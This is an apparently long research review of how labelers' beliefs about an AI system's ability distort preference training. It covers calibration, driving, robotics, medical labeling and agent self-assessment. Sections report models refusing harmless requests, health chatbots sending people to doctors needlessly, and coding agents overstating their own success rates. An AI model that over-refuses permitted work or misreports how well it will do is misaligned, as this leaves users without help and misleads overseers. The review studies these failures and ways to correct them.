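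Trust has little effect when a labeler compares two equally confident answers from the same model, because it raises the labeler's estimate of both. It matters more when one reply is an attempt at an answer and the other is "I don't know". Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one −2, and "I don't know" 0. If two labelers can't check the answer, one who expects the model to be right 90 per cent of the time values the attempt at 0.7, and one who expects 50 per cent values it at −0.5. With the inverse temperature of 2 used earlier, the first chooses the attempt 80 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. Labelers who overestimate a model could therefore train it to answer when it should admit ignorance, and those who underestimate it could train it to hold back answers it knows.

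### Overconfident answers

Reward models do tend to favour confident answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how several of them scored direct and uncertain wording. Ideally, direct wording should not lower the score of a right answer or raise the score of a wrong one. All the reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were direct. Their accuracy at picking out the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when that answer expressed uncertainty. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) cites an earlier study that found the same bias towards high stated confidence.

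Labelers could have introduced this bias, because reward models of this kind learn from preferences. Labelers who think a model is usually right may see its expressions of doubt as unnecessary. The bias could also arise because labelers find direct answers easier to use, take confidence as a sign of knowledge, or fail to notice mistakes. None of these studies measured what labelers believed about the model's ability, so those beliefs are only a possible cause.

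Models can also become overconfident without any labelers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small language models with different automatic rewards. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence. Such a reward adds no penalty for expressing certainty in a wrong answer.

Rewards based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, produced well-calibrated models. The Brier score penalises a stated confidence *c* by (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and by *c*² if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is

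p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

Suppose a model is penalized by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average penalty is smallest when its stated confidence equals its probability of being right. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60 per cent confidence and 0.40 if it states 100 per cent. A reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence lacks this penalty and can also produce an overconfident model, so overconfidence is weak evidence that labelers overestimated the model.

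### Excessive refusal

Labels for harmlessness could make a model refuse too often even if labelers judge its ability correctly. Liang and colleagues note that developers typically ask evaluators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. A labeler who judges only harmlessness will rarely prefer another reply to a refusal, because a reply that contains no information can do little harm. A model trained mainly on such labels could learn to avoid difficult subjects altogether.

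Both underestimating and overestimating the model could add to this. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A labeler who doubts the model's knowledge of chemistry may prefer a refusal because the answer could leave out a dangerous combination. Another may prefer a refusal out of worry that the model, which they think is very capable, will go on to explain how to make a poisonous gas. We therefore can't infer from a refusal label whether the labeler under- or overestimated the model.

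Liang and colleagues tested their shopping models on requests about private information, where refusal counted as the better response. The original model refused 62 per cent of the time. Training on immediate ratings lowered this to 58 per cent, and training on ratings given after the simulated outcome raised it to 71 per cent. These results don't show which way preference training generally pushes models. They also don't measure excessive refusal, which would require testing harmless requests that the model ought to answer. Capability belief is again only a possible cause, because the refusal rates don't reveal what labelers thought the model could do.

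### When the labeler is a model

Developers increasingly use language models as labelers, though it isn't obvious that these models have beliefs about AI ability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model can usefully be said to have beliefs. The method infers a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, from a model's outputs and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The number predicted responses well for highly capable models, so it is reasonable to ask what an AI labeler assumes about the system it is judging, though a belief that predicts behavior well can still be false.

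Using a model instead of people as the labeler doesn't solve the problem of judging too early. In the shopping experiment, the labeler was Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than the chatbots it rated. A chatbot trained on its immediate ratings still left real customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

Models also misjudge their own accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have also found in people.

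To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers asked models to predict a person's age at death and estimate the chance that the prediction was within a given number of years. When the allowed error was only one year, the hardest version, the models' average confidence was 34 per cent, but their true chance of being right was just under 10 per cent. Across all versions, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by choosing a better-calibrated labeler, although the results may differ for newer models.

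One of the six tests was closer to labeling. Michael and colleagues showed the models existing answers, about half of them deliberately false, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models were again overconfident, here meaning too ready to believe the answers. But the researchers did not ask them to predict how well the system that wrote the answers would perform on its next task.

If AI labelers judge other systems as they judge themselves, they will overestimate success rates on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. This can make the trained system too bold or too cautious, depending on the success rate needed to make a task worth attempting. Suppose a labeler's estimate is always halfway between the true success rate and 80 per cent. If a database repair is worth attempting only at 90 per cent or above, and the agent's true success rate is 98 per cent, the labeler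 estimates 89 per cent and wrongly prefers that the agent ask for help. If another task is worth attempting at 60 per cent, and the agent's true success rate is only 50 per cent, the labeler estimates 65 per cent and wrongly prefers the attempt.

If one model supplies every label, its mistaken beliefs can affect the whole dataset, with no other labelers to offset them. The risk may be greater if the labeler is a copy of the model being trained, because it may lack the knowledge needed to spot that model's mistakes.

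## What changes where failures are costly?

When a failure would do more harm, a smaller mistake about a system's ability can reverse a label. In driving, robotics and medicine, a system may have to succeed 99 times in 100 before a risk is worth taking, and labelers can't tell from a few clips whether it succeeds 99 times or 98. Most of the evidence on how people judge systems' ability in these fields comes from passengers, bystanders and paid volunteers, so it applies to labelers only indirectly.

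### A threshold close to certainty

Suppose a risky action gains 1 point if it succeeds and loses L points if it fails, while the safe action is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, the risky action is worth p − (1 − p)L. This is above 0 only if

p > L / (1 + L)

Vafa and colleagues used the same formula for how sure a person should be before relying on a model's answer.

| Cost of a failure (L) | Success rate needed | Change in value for each percentage point of error |
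|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 10.01 |

If a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 100, a labeler who assumes a success rate of 99.5 per cent values the risky action at 0.995 − 0.5, or 0.495, and prefers it. If the true rate is 98 per cent, the action is worth 0.98 − 2, or −1.02, so an error of only 1.5 percentage points makes the label wrong. If a failure lost only 1 point, the same error would change the value by 0.03 and the label would still be correct.

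Underestimating the AI's success rate loses fewer points than overestimating it. If labelers assume a rate of 98 per cent when the true rate is 99.5, they choose the safe action and give up an average of 0.495 points. An underestimate can lose at most the 1 point that a certain success would have brought, while an overestimate can lose up to 100.

### What ten clean runs show

Suppose a labeler thinks a system is equally likely to have a success rate of 98 or 99.5 per cent, then watches it succeed ten times in a row. A system with the higher rate would do this 95 per cent of the time, and one with the lower rate 82 per cent. The labeler should now give the higher rate a 54 per cent chance, up from 50. After 100 successes in a row, that chance rises to 82 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system is above the 99 per cent threshold, someone would have to watch about 300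 runs without a single failure, not counting clips that stop before the outcome.

A single failure can also mislead, by making a system look less reliable than it is. The better system will fail at least once in about 5 per cent of ten-run samples. If it fails once, a labeler who treats nine successes in ten as its true success rate will rule out a risk that the system should take.

Failures in the rollouts can alert labelers to their overconfidence, but rare failures may take a long time to appear. A system that fails 2 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing its first 34 attempts without a failure. If the system is a real car, labelers learn that they were overconfident from a crash.

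Dangerous situations can be rare too. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched records of 6.4 million miles of driving for unusual and difficult situations, such as animals or furniture on the road. Automatic filters followed by human review left about 0.03 per cent of the total. At that rate, a labeler who watched 100 randomly chosen clips would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing one such situation or more. The labeler would therefore have to judge how the car handles them from something else, such as how it drives in ordinary traffic.

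### Trust after a robot fails

People's confidence in a robot can change a lot after one or two demonstrations. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined these answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the average score changed after the first video.

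| What the robot did in the first video | Video ended with the failure | Robot then succeeded in the same video |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded at once | | +1.31 |

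The standard errors are between 0.7 and 0.9, and the difference among the five failures narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. But clumsiness seems to have lowered people's opinion of the robot more than choosing the wrong object did, and 42 per cent of those who saw the robot throw away the thermos counted that as a success. Labelers who react this way could overrate a robot that moves smoothly but picks the wrong object, and picking the wrong object would be a serious fault in a robot that hands out medicines.

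Everyone then watched two more successes, after which 95 per cent chose the robot over the coin with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. One participant who had seen the marker go into the mug wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved". Two successes in three attempts are a reasonable basis for preferring the robot to a coin toss, but not for trusting it with a task that requires 99 per cent success. We can't tell from the bets whether participants would have made that distinction, because they only compared the robot with a 50 per cent chance.

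Trust can also recover without further evidence of ability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's trust score for a robot that delivered materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success, fell to 57.0 after a failure, and returned to 65.6 after the robot displayed a sad face and apologised.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes another experiment, a mock fire in which a guide robot pointed people away from the door they had come in by and towards an exit at the back of the building. The abstract of the resulting paper, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, reports that all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it guide people badly. They may have trusted its ability, or just done as they were told in a smoke-filled corridor. The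 researchers suggest that the robot had become an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. A labeler's situation at a desk is probably closer to those simulations.

### How cautiously people want to be driven

The driving study of labelers used a crash video to change people's preferences, but people tend to favour cautious automated cars even without such a video. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator and later had them ride as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles, one of which was secretly their own. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Most preferred the style they believed was theirs, but on each task about half or more failed to recognise their actual driving.

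The result is less general than it sounds. The difference was significant in only two of the four driving tasks, and in another the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The main test also treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent observations. But a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic.

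Passengers may prefer caution because they want a gentle ride, even if they trust the car. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people like lower speeds when someone else is in control. The 2024 study suggests that people may accept more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology. If so, part of their caution comes from doubt about what the car can do, and preferences collected while automated cars are new will be more cautious than the same people's preferences a few years later.

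Driverless cars have caused trouble by being too cautious. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports complaints that Waymo's driverless taxis hesitated when merging and sat for minutes behind badly parked vehicles. In the radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (WUKY, 2025), the journalist Katherine Bindley explains that Waymo made the cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. Observers have since seen some of the cars change lanes without signalling, and police stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Waymo says its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. Neither source links the original caution to preference labels, and it may have come entirely from engineers' decisions.

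Many recent preference-trained driving systems don't rely on people comparing clips. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to produce the comparisons. DriveDPO combines similarity to human driving with safety scores calculated from rules. TakeAD uses the moments when an expert driver took over from the car. Beliefs about ability probably matter a good deal in TakeAD, because a driver takes over when they expect the car to fail. A nervous driver will interrupt some manoeuvres that the car would have completed, and the system may learn to avoid those manoeuvres.

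*VL-DPO* (2026) gets preference labels from a model that interprets images and text. The model supplies up to 11 comparisons per scene, compared with three from people. When the researchers combined each set of labels with imitation of the path that people rated highest, the model's labels led to slightly better agreement with human ratings (a score of 8.16 against 8.01), but the planned paths were further from the ones actually driven. The score doesn't measure how often the car would crash, because it is based on expert ratings of five-second paths.

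*Drive My Way* (2026) trains a car to follow requests for conservative, neutral or aggressive driving. In one test, people watched short clips and judged whether the driving matched the requested style. A car could pass this test for aggressive driving without being skilled enough to drive that way safely.

### Health advice that errs on the safe side

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it is dangerous for a chatbot to send everyone with a symptom to a doctor, especially for people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Repeated warnings can reinforce their fears and lead to excessive cleaning, needless tests or avoidance of clinics. Such caution can look responsible because wrongly telling someone a symptom is harmless may lead to a death, while correctly doing so saves an unnecessary trip.

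The evidence is a small test of three chatbots in August 2025. Two members of the team who have or have had OCD helped write 21 questions about unlikely dangers, such as catching rabies from a dog that had passed close by. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended unnecessary medical visits in 11 of its 21 answers, GPT-5 in four and Qwen in none. Gemini acknowledged that the risk was low in 13 answers, GPT-5 in 20 and Qwen in all 21. In a separate example, someone had a small wound from a softball bat and had heard that bats carry rabies. Gemini and Qwen both urged immediate medical attention.

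Some chatbots in the test gave needlessly alarming answers, but Guo and colleagues did not measure whether anyone came to harm. One of the researchers classified the answers, and a second rater who checked ten of them agreed only moderately. The test included no real emergencies, so a chatbot that reassured everyone would have scored very well.

In response to the objection that caution does less harm overall, Guo and colleagues cite research that 30 to 50 per cent of people who look up health questions online already have health anxiety. They suggest several causes for the caution, including companies' fear of liability and models' poor ability to tell harmless symptoms from dangerous ones, but they don't blame labelers' beliefs. A developer whose model can't tell these symptoms apart may make it warn everybody, much as Ana, who knew only the average success rate, rejected all ten overtakes.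 A model that was better at telling them apart could reassure more people without missing more emergencies.

### Should labelers be cautious on purpose?

The case for deliberately underestimating an AI's ability is that overestimating it can do much more harm. With L at 100, needless caution loses at most 1 point at a time, and developers can relax it when they have better evidence, but they can't undo a fatal crash. A failure may also do more damage than anyone assumed. At a success rate of 99.5 per cent, the risky action is worth taking if a failure loses 100 points but not if it loses 300.

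However, labelers can be careful without distorting their estimates. A labeler who thinks success rates of 98 and 99.5 per cent are equally likely should use the average, 98.75. The risky action is then worth −0.26, which is already a reason to choose the safe one. A labeler who knows that the rate is 99.5 per cent but subtracts a point for safety counts the harm from failure twice and rejects an action worth taking.

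The safe action may also lose points. If it loses C points, the success rate above which the risky action is better falls to (L − C) / (1 + L). Suppose stopping in the road loses 5 points because it blocks an ambulance. The threshold drops from 99 to 94 per cent, so a car that succeeds 98 per cent of the time should keep going. A labeler who deliberately assumes 93 per cent will make it stop, which loses about 4 points more on average than continuing.

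Hidden caution is also hard to inspect. From labels alone, the developer can't tell whether it comes from distrust of the car, a strong dislike of falls, or deliberate underestimation. The developer can test and change a written limit, such as a maximum measured rate of falls.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tried a more explicit approach at OpenAI. They point out that labelers without precise instructions may fall back on personal biases and make a model overly cautious. Their method uses a language model to check whether short statements are true of each answer, such as that it refuses or that it criticises the user, and adds a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary reward. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels and 95.8 for training on helpfulness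 alone. The rules only adjust a reward, so a high enough score for helpfulness could outweigh them.

Written rules can be wrong too. Xu and colleagues note that a common driving score heavily penalizes leaving the road, even though a car may need to go partly off it to avoid an accident. But engineers can find and correct that penalty much more easily than a habit shared by hundreds of labelers.

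### Labels that outlive the system

A label that is right for one system can be wrong for another. Suppose a delivery robot can take the stairs or a slow lift. Compared with taking the lift, a safe climb gains 1 point and a fall loses 100. If the robot climbs safely 98 per cent of the time, labelers rightly prefer the lift. If the company reuses their labels for a new robot that climbs safely 99.5 per cent of the time, the new robot also takes the lift and misses out on an average of 0.495 points per trip. If the company instead collects labels for the better robot and reuses them for a cheaper model whose weaker motors let it climb safely only 98 per cent of the time, the cheaper model takes the stairs and loses an average of 1.02 points per trip.

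This is an inference from how the labels work, and no experiment seems to have measured it. Mu and colleagues warn that safety data can go out of date as models become more capable and guidelines change, and that replacing the data is expensive. But they mean changes in what developers want from a model, and they did not study labelers' beliefs about its ability.

Labels avoid this danger if they show only how bad a fall is, because each new robot can then learn from practice whether to use the stairs. If the old labels favour the stairs or the lift, a change to weaker hardware is more urgent to address than a change to stronger hardware, because a fall may be the first sign that the labels no longer fit the robot.

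## How can labelers' beliefs be measured and corrected?

A team can measure what labelers believe about a system by asking them to predict its results and then running it. Correcting those beliefs is harder. Researchers have proposed several remedies, and some have worked in related settings, but no study discussed here has corrected people's beliefs about a system and then trained the system on their labels to see whether it improved.

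### Checking predictions against results

For a self-driving car, the measurement could go as follows:

1. The team picks 100 manoeuvres similar to those in the clips that labelers will compare.
2. Before labeling starts, each labeler estimates the chance that the current car will complete each manoeuvre.
3. The team runs the car on all of them, several times each if luck affects the result.
4. The team groups the estimates by size and compares each group with the car's actual success rate.

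Labelers need a reason to answer honestly. The team could pay them according to the Brier score, which rewards honest estimates.

Suppose labelers say 90 per cent for manoeuvres that the car completes 70 per cent of the time. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate would turn 10 per cent into −10, so it is better to correct the odds. A 90 per cent chance means odds of 9 to 1, and a 70 per cent chance means odds of about 2.33 to 1, which is 3.86 times lower. An estimate of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. Dividing by 3.86 gives 4.93 to 1, or about 83 per cent. This is the same as subtracting a fixed amount from the logarithm of the odds:

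ln(0.90 / 0.10) − ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35

ln(0.95 / 0.05) − 1.35 = 2.94 − 1.35 = 1.59, which is a chance of 83 per cent

The result is less precise than it looks. If the 70 per cent comes from 100 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 61 to 79 per cent, and the corrected estimate anywhere from 77 to 89. The same shift may also be wrong for other estimates. Suppose labelers also say 60 per cent for manoeuvres that the car completes half the time. Fitting both results requires a slope as well as a shift:

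corrected log-odds = 0.47 × stated log-odds − 0.19

The estimate of 95 per cent now becomes 77 per cent instead of 83. The difference matters most where failures are serious. On the cliff road, the car needs a success rate of about 96.3 per cent, and the simple shift turns a stated 99 per cent into 96.2, just below that rate. The label would therefore depend on a correction that the team had checked only at 90 per cent.

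Shifting every estimate in the same way can fix a labeler's average confidence, but it keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't help a labeler who doesn't know which manoeuvres are dangerous.

The correction applies to the probabilities labelers state, not to preferences they have already given. If a labeler chose the cliff road believing the car was 99 per cent reliable, the team can't tell which road the labeler would have chosen if they had believed the corrected figure, because that depends on how bad the labeler thinks a fall is. The team could ask labelers again about the pairs where the correction is large, or give the measured beliefs to an algorithm that infers goals and beliefs separately.

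The current car is also only a proxy for the trained one, since a labeler may know exactly how well the car drives today and still misjudge how much it will improve. To check this, the team could ask labelers to predict how well the next version will drive, then train that version and score the predictions. After several rounds, the team would know whether labelers usually expect too much or too little progress. But the team would get results for the final version only after labeling had ended.

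### Telling labelers about known limits

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about limitations they would not otherwise notice, such as gaps in the training data or a car's unusually wide turning circle. They also suggest telling labelers what the developers think the system is likely to do well and badly. This takes little effort. The owner in Gong and Zhang's example, who gave a robot vacuum cleaner a low rating for skipping the living room, needed only one sentence about hardwood floors.

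No study here directly tests briefing labelers on a system's weaknesses. A long briefing could tire them, as the training may have done in one experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Dandekar and colleagues say that labelers may also need technical knowledge to use such information.

Vague information can also replace one mistake with another. If labelers hear that a car "has trouble on ice", one might imagine that it fails on one drive in ten and another that it fails on one in a thousand. If they hear only about faults, they may underestimate the car everywhere else. Measured rates, such as 70 of the last 100 overtakes completed, are more useful. But developers can only report the limits they know about, and labelers may assume a short list is complete.

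### Showing labelers the current system

Labelers could instead watch rollouts of the current policy before they start, and watch new ones as training proceeds. Dandekar and colleagues point out that this adds only one step to the usual process, because developers already have the policy and need only run it. Labelers could also see how their earlier answers had changed the policy's behaviour.

In the driving study, one video was enough to shift preferences. But the researchers chose the videos to show either competent driving or crashes, so the study did not test whether a fair sample of a car's driving makes people's beliefs more accurate. Dandekar and colleagues say that training a system on such labels would require many more of them, and they leave this to future work.

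The main drawback is that watching rollouts takes labelers' time. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a comparison took three to five seconds, so watching ten minutes of rollouts would take as long as 120 to 200 comparisons. Repeating this at every stage of training could noticeably reduce the number of labels.

A handful of rollouts is unlikely to include a rare failure, so the team should also give the totals. Accurate knowledge of the current system can also be harmful if labelers assume the system won't improve, as in the example of the three roads. Labelers therefore need some idea of how much the car has improved since the last round. It is unclear what a useful demonstration would be for a language model working as an agent, because a single task can involve hours of work and thousands of lines of text.

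### Showing the outcome before asking

Labelers don't have to predict what happens next if they can see it. Liang and colleagues showed labelers the results of simulated purchases for their shopping chatbot. The simulation does not use the chatbot's claims to work out the result, so a false claim cannot change it. Liang and colleagues argue that this protects the ratings even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot gains nothing by exploiting the simulation's errors.

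The method also worked for chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses. In the test with real shoppers, people's first ratings of the chatbot trained this way were correlated with how much they actually benefited (p = 0.0005). There was no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). However, a language model supplied the training labels, so the results don't show how much human labelers' beliefs would improve.

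For a car, the simulator would have to continue each clip with the car's own driving. This replaces the labeler's guess with a real result, but only for the current version of the car. Seeing just one continuation can also mislead labelers. Suppose a manoeuvre gains 1 point if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, and the car succeeds 98 times in 100. The manoeuvre loses 1.02 points on average. But if labelers see one result per clip and always pick the better one, 98 labels out of 100 will favour the manoeuvre over a safe action worth 0. Labelers should instead see the results of all 100 continuations, 98 successes and two failures. Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

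Outcomes are easiest to show when the system writes software. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that runs two programs written by different language models and lets visitors try both before voting. The site shows the programs only when both are ready, so that speed does not affect the vote. In five months, the researchers collected more than 14,000 conversations, of which 4,731 met their conditions for ranking the models.

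They also tested language models as judges, and most agreed with the human votes more often when they had the results of running the code. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human voters had also seen the programs run before voting. A judge with the same information would probably agree with them more often whether or not its judgments were right.

Even then, people's preferences can be hard to establish. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed the same votes and found wide variation in how many were needed to tell which of two models people preferred. Running a program shows whether it works, but people also care whether the code is readable and easy to maintain.

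### Wording answers to match the model's confidence

When a labeler can't check an answer, the answer's wording could show how doubtful it is. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by showing 179 people answers worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The wording strongly affected how likely people thought the answer was to be right, even though it did not depend on the model's internal confidence.

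The researchers then kept only the estimates for answers whose wording matched the model's confidence. For all three models, these estimates were better calibrated, and people distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. However, the researchers simulated the remedy by discarding data after the experiment. No participant saw reliable wording throughout a session, so we don't know whether people would learn to trust it or start to ignore it after a few confident mistakes.

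Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They were better at recognising a doubtful answer but usually didn't know the right one. This may be less of a problem for labelers, because someone choosing between an attempted answer and "I don't know" only has to judge whether the attempt is likely enough to be right.

The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, and the researchers had to prompt the model twice, once for the answer and its confidence and again for the explanation. It also depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the answers are used for training, labelers who prefer confident answers will train the model to sound confident, and its wording will no longer reflect its uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may be one reason models' explanations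 are too convincing. A developer could avoid this problem by adding the statement of confidence in a separate step that the training cannot change.

### Feedback and recalibration in a field experiment

The best evidence that a team can correct labelers' judgements on a working platform comes from medical image labeling. People tend to overlook rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this tendency, run on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants looked for blasts, a type of cancerous blood cell. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

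In every group, 20 per cent of the images that needed labels showed blast cells. A third of all the images people saw were test images with known answers, and participants learned after each of these whether they had been right. For some groups, 20 per cent of the test images showed blasts, and for others 50 per cent did. The groups that saw more blasts in the test images missed fewer in the images that needed labels but raised more false alarms, so their errors were more evenly balanced.

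The researchers also recalibrated the probabilities, using the same kind of slope and shift as in the car example. They fitted the formula to each person's answers on the test images, averaged the corrected answers of nine people for each image, and then fitted the formula again to these averages. The table gives the approximate results when 20 per cent of the feedback images showed blasts.

| Label | Blasts missed | False alarms |
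|---|---|---|
| One person, no recalibration | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated individually | 60% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually | 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually and as a group | 9% | 3% |

Recalibrating each person separately made them miss more blasts. Someone who labeled the minimum of 200 images had seen only about 67 test images, including about 13 blasts, which is little data for a correction. The group correction used everyone's test answers and worked much better. About three quarters of the images that the group had given a 29 to 43 per cent probability of showing a blast did show one, and the correction raised the probability for many of these images above 50 per cent.

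Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition models on the labels, and the models largely reproduced the labelers' errors. The yes-or-no labels missed 28 per cent of the blasts, and models trained on them missed 24 per cent. Among the groups whose feedback contained 20 per cent blasts, models trained on labels with the group correction missed the fewest blasts. All the models were less well calibrated than the labels they were trained on, so a trained model still needs to be checked even if its labels have been corrected.

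Adding labelers would not have been a reliable alternative. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which only 10 per cent of the images showed blasts. Individuals missed 51.1 per cent of the blasts, and the majority vote of seven people missed even more. If three people each have a 48.9 per cent chance of recognising a blast, the chance that most of them recognise it is only 48.4 per cent.

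Whether a cell is a blast is a matter of fact, so the researchers could compare the labels with the right answers. The team can't check in this way whether a fast drive is better than a cautious one, but it can check labelers' predictions about the car by running it. The recalibration method therefore suits those predictions, and a correction based on all the labelers is probably safer than a separate one for each.

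The change in feedback is harder to apply to labelers. Showing them more of a car's failures might help them recognise the situations where it fails. But if half the drives they see end in a crash, they may think the car crashes half the time and become much too cautious.

### Asking the system how well it will do

Current AI systems are poor at estimating their own chance of success, which limits the easier approach of asking them for a figure and passing it on to labelers. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents built on three leading models of late 2025 the same 100 programming tasks. For each task, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. An AUC of 0.5 again means the estimates are no better than guessing.

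| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Labelers who relied on the Gemini agent's estimate would expect it to succeed more than three times as often as it did. Its estimates before the work were even higher, averaging 99 per cent. Seeing the finished code did not help any of the models tell good work from bad. It may have made them slightly worse, but the differences are too small to be certain. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the agent reviewing it.

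Estimates made partway through a task were not much better. The GPT and Claude agents usually became less confident as they worked, but by about the same amount whether they eventually succeeded or failed.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The share of failed tasks given an estimate of 70 per cent or more then fell from 72 to 45 per cent. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for successes and failures by almost the same amount. Rescaling the original estimates gave much better calibration, with an error of 0.01 compared with 0.30. The rescaled estimates still did not show which tasks would fail, just as Ana's estimates of the overtakes were right on average but did not help in choosing between them.

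Asking several models is also an unreliable check. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were correct.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found overconfidence: every model they tested overestimated its chances of success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would complete, though the Claude models improved somewhat. Only some models became less overconfident after failing at earlier tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which tested models on command-line tasks, the average estimate of success was 13 to 41 percentage points too high, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

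An agent's estimate may still be useful where a trial run would be expensive or dangerous. The team would first have to compare the agent's estimates with real results on similar tasks, as it would with labelers' estimates.

### Informing labelers or steering them

The methods that correct labelers' beliefs can also manipulate them. For example, a developer who wanted a car to drive more boldly could show labelers only its best drives. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish informing labelers from manipulating them by whether the demonstrations are representative of the system's behavior. They recommend showing unfiltered rollouts from the current policy, because hiding failures undermines labelers' autonomy and makes their labels less reliable.

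It may be hard to notice when a developer crosses this line and starts steering labelers. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not detect that researchers had swapped their stated preferences, and standard tests of the reward models did not reveal the resulting label problems. Those annotators were mistaken about their own choices, not about an AI system, but the result suggests that neither labelers nor standard tests can be relied on to expose steering.

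Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's labels by rewording the question, without using a demonstration or giving them a false picture of the system. Every question needs some wording, so developers can't avoid this influence completely, but they can report which wording labelers saw and whether labelers answered differently when the wording changed.

Representative clips can also give a false impression. If a car crashes in 5 per cent of its drives and labelers watch ten drives chosen at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that they will see no crash. Labelers who see no crash can't tell by watching whether the developer deliberately left crashes out, so they also need to know how the developer chose the clips and how often the car crashed overall, for example in 10 of its last 200 drives. The developer could then add extra clips of crashes to show how they happen, as long as labelers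 know that crashes are less common than the clips suggest.

The team can then repeat the measurement. If the demonstrations informed labelers, their predictions should be closer to the car's actual success rate than before. A shift towards the labels the developer hoped for doesn't by itself show that labelers are better informed, because misleading clips could produce the same shift.
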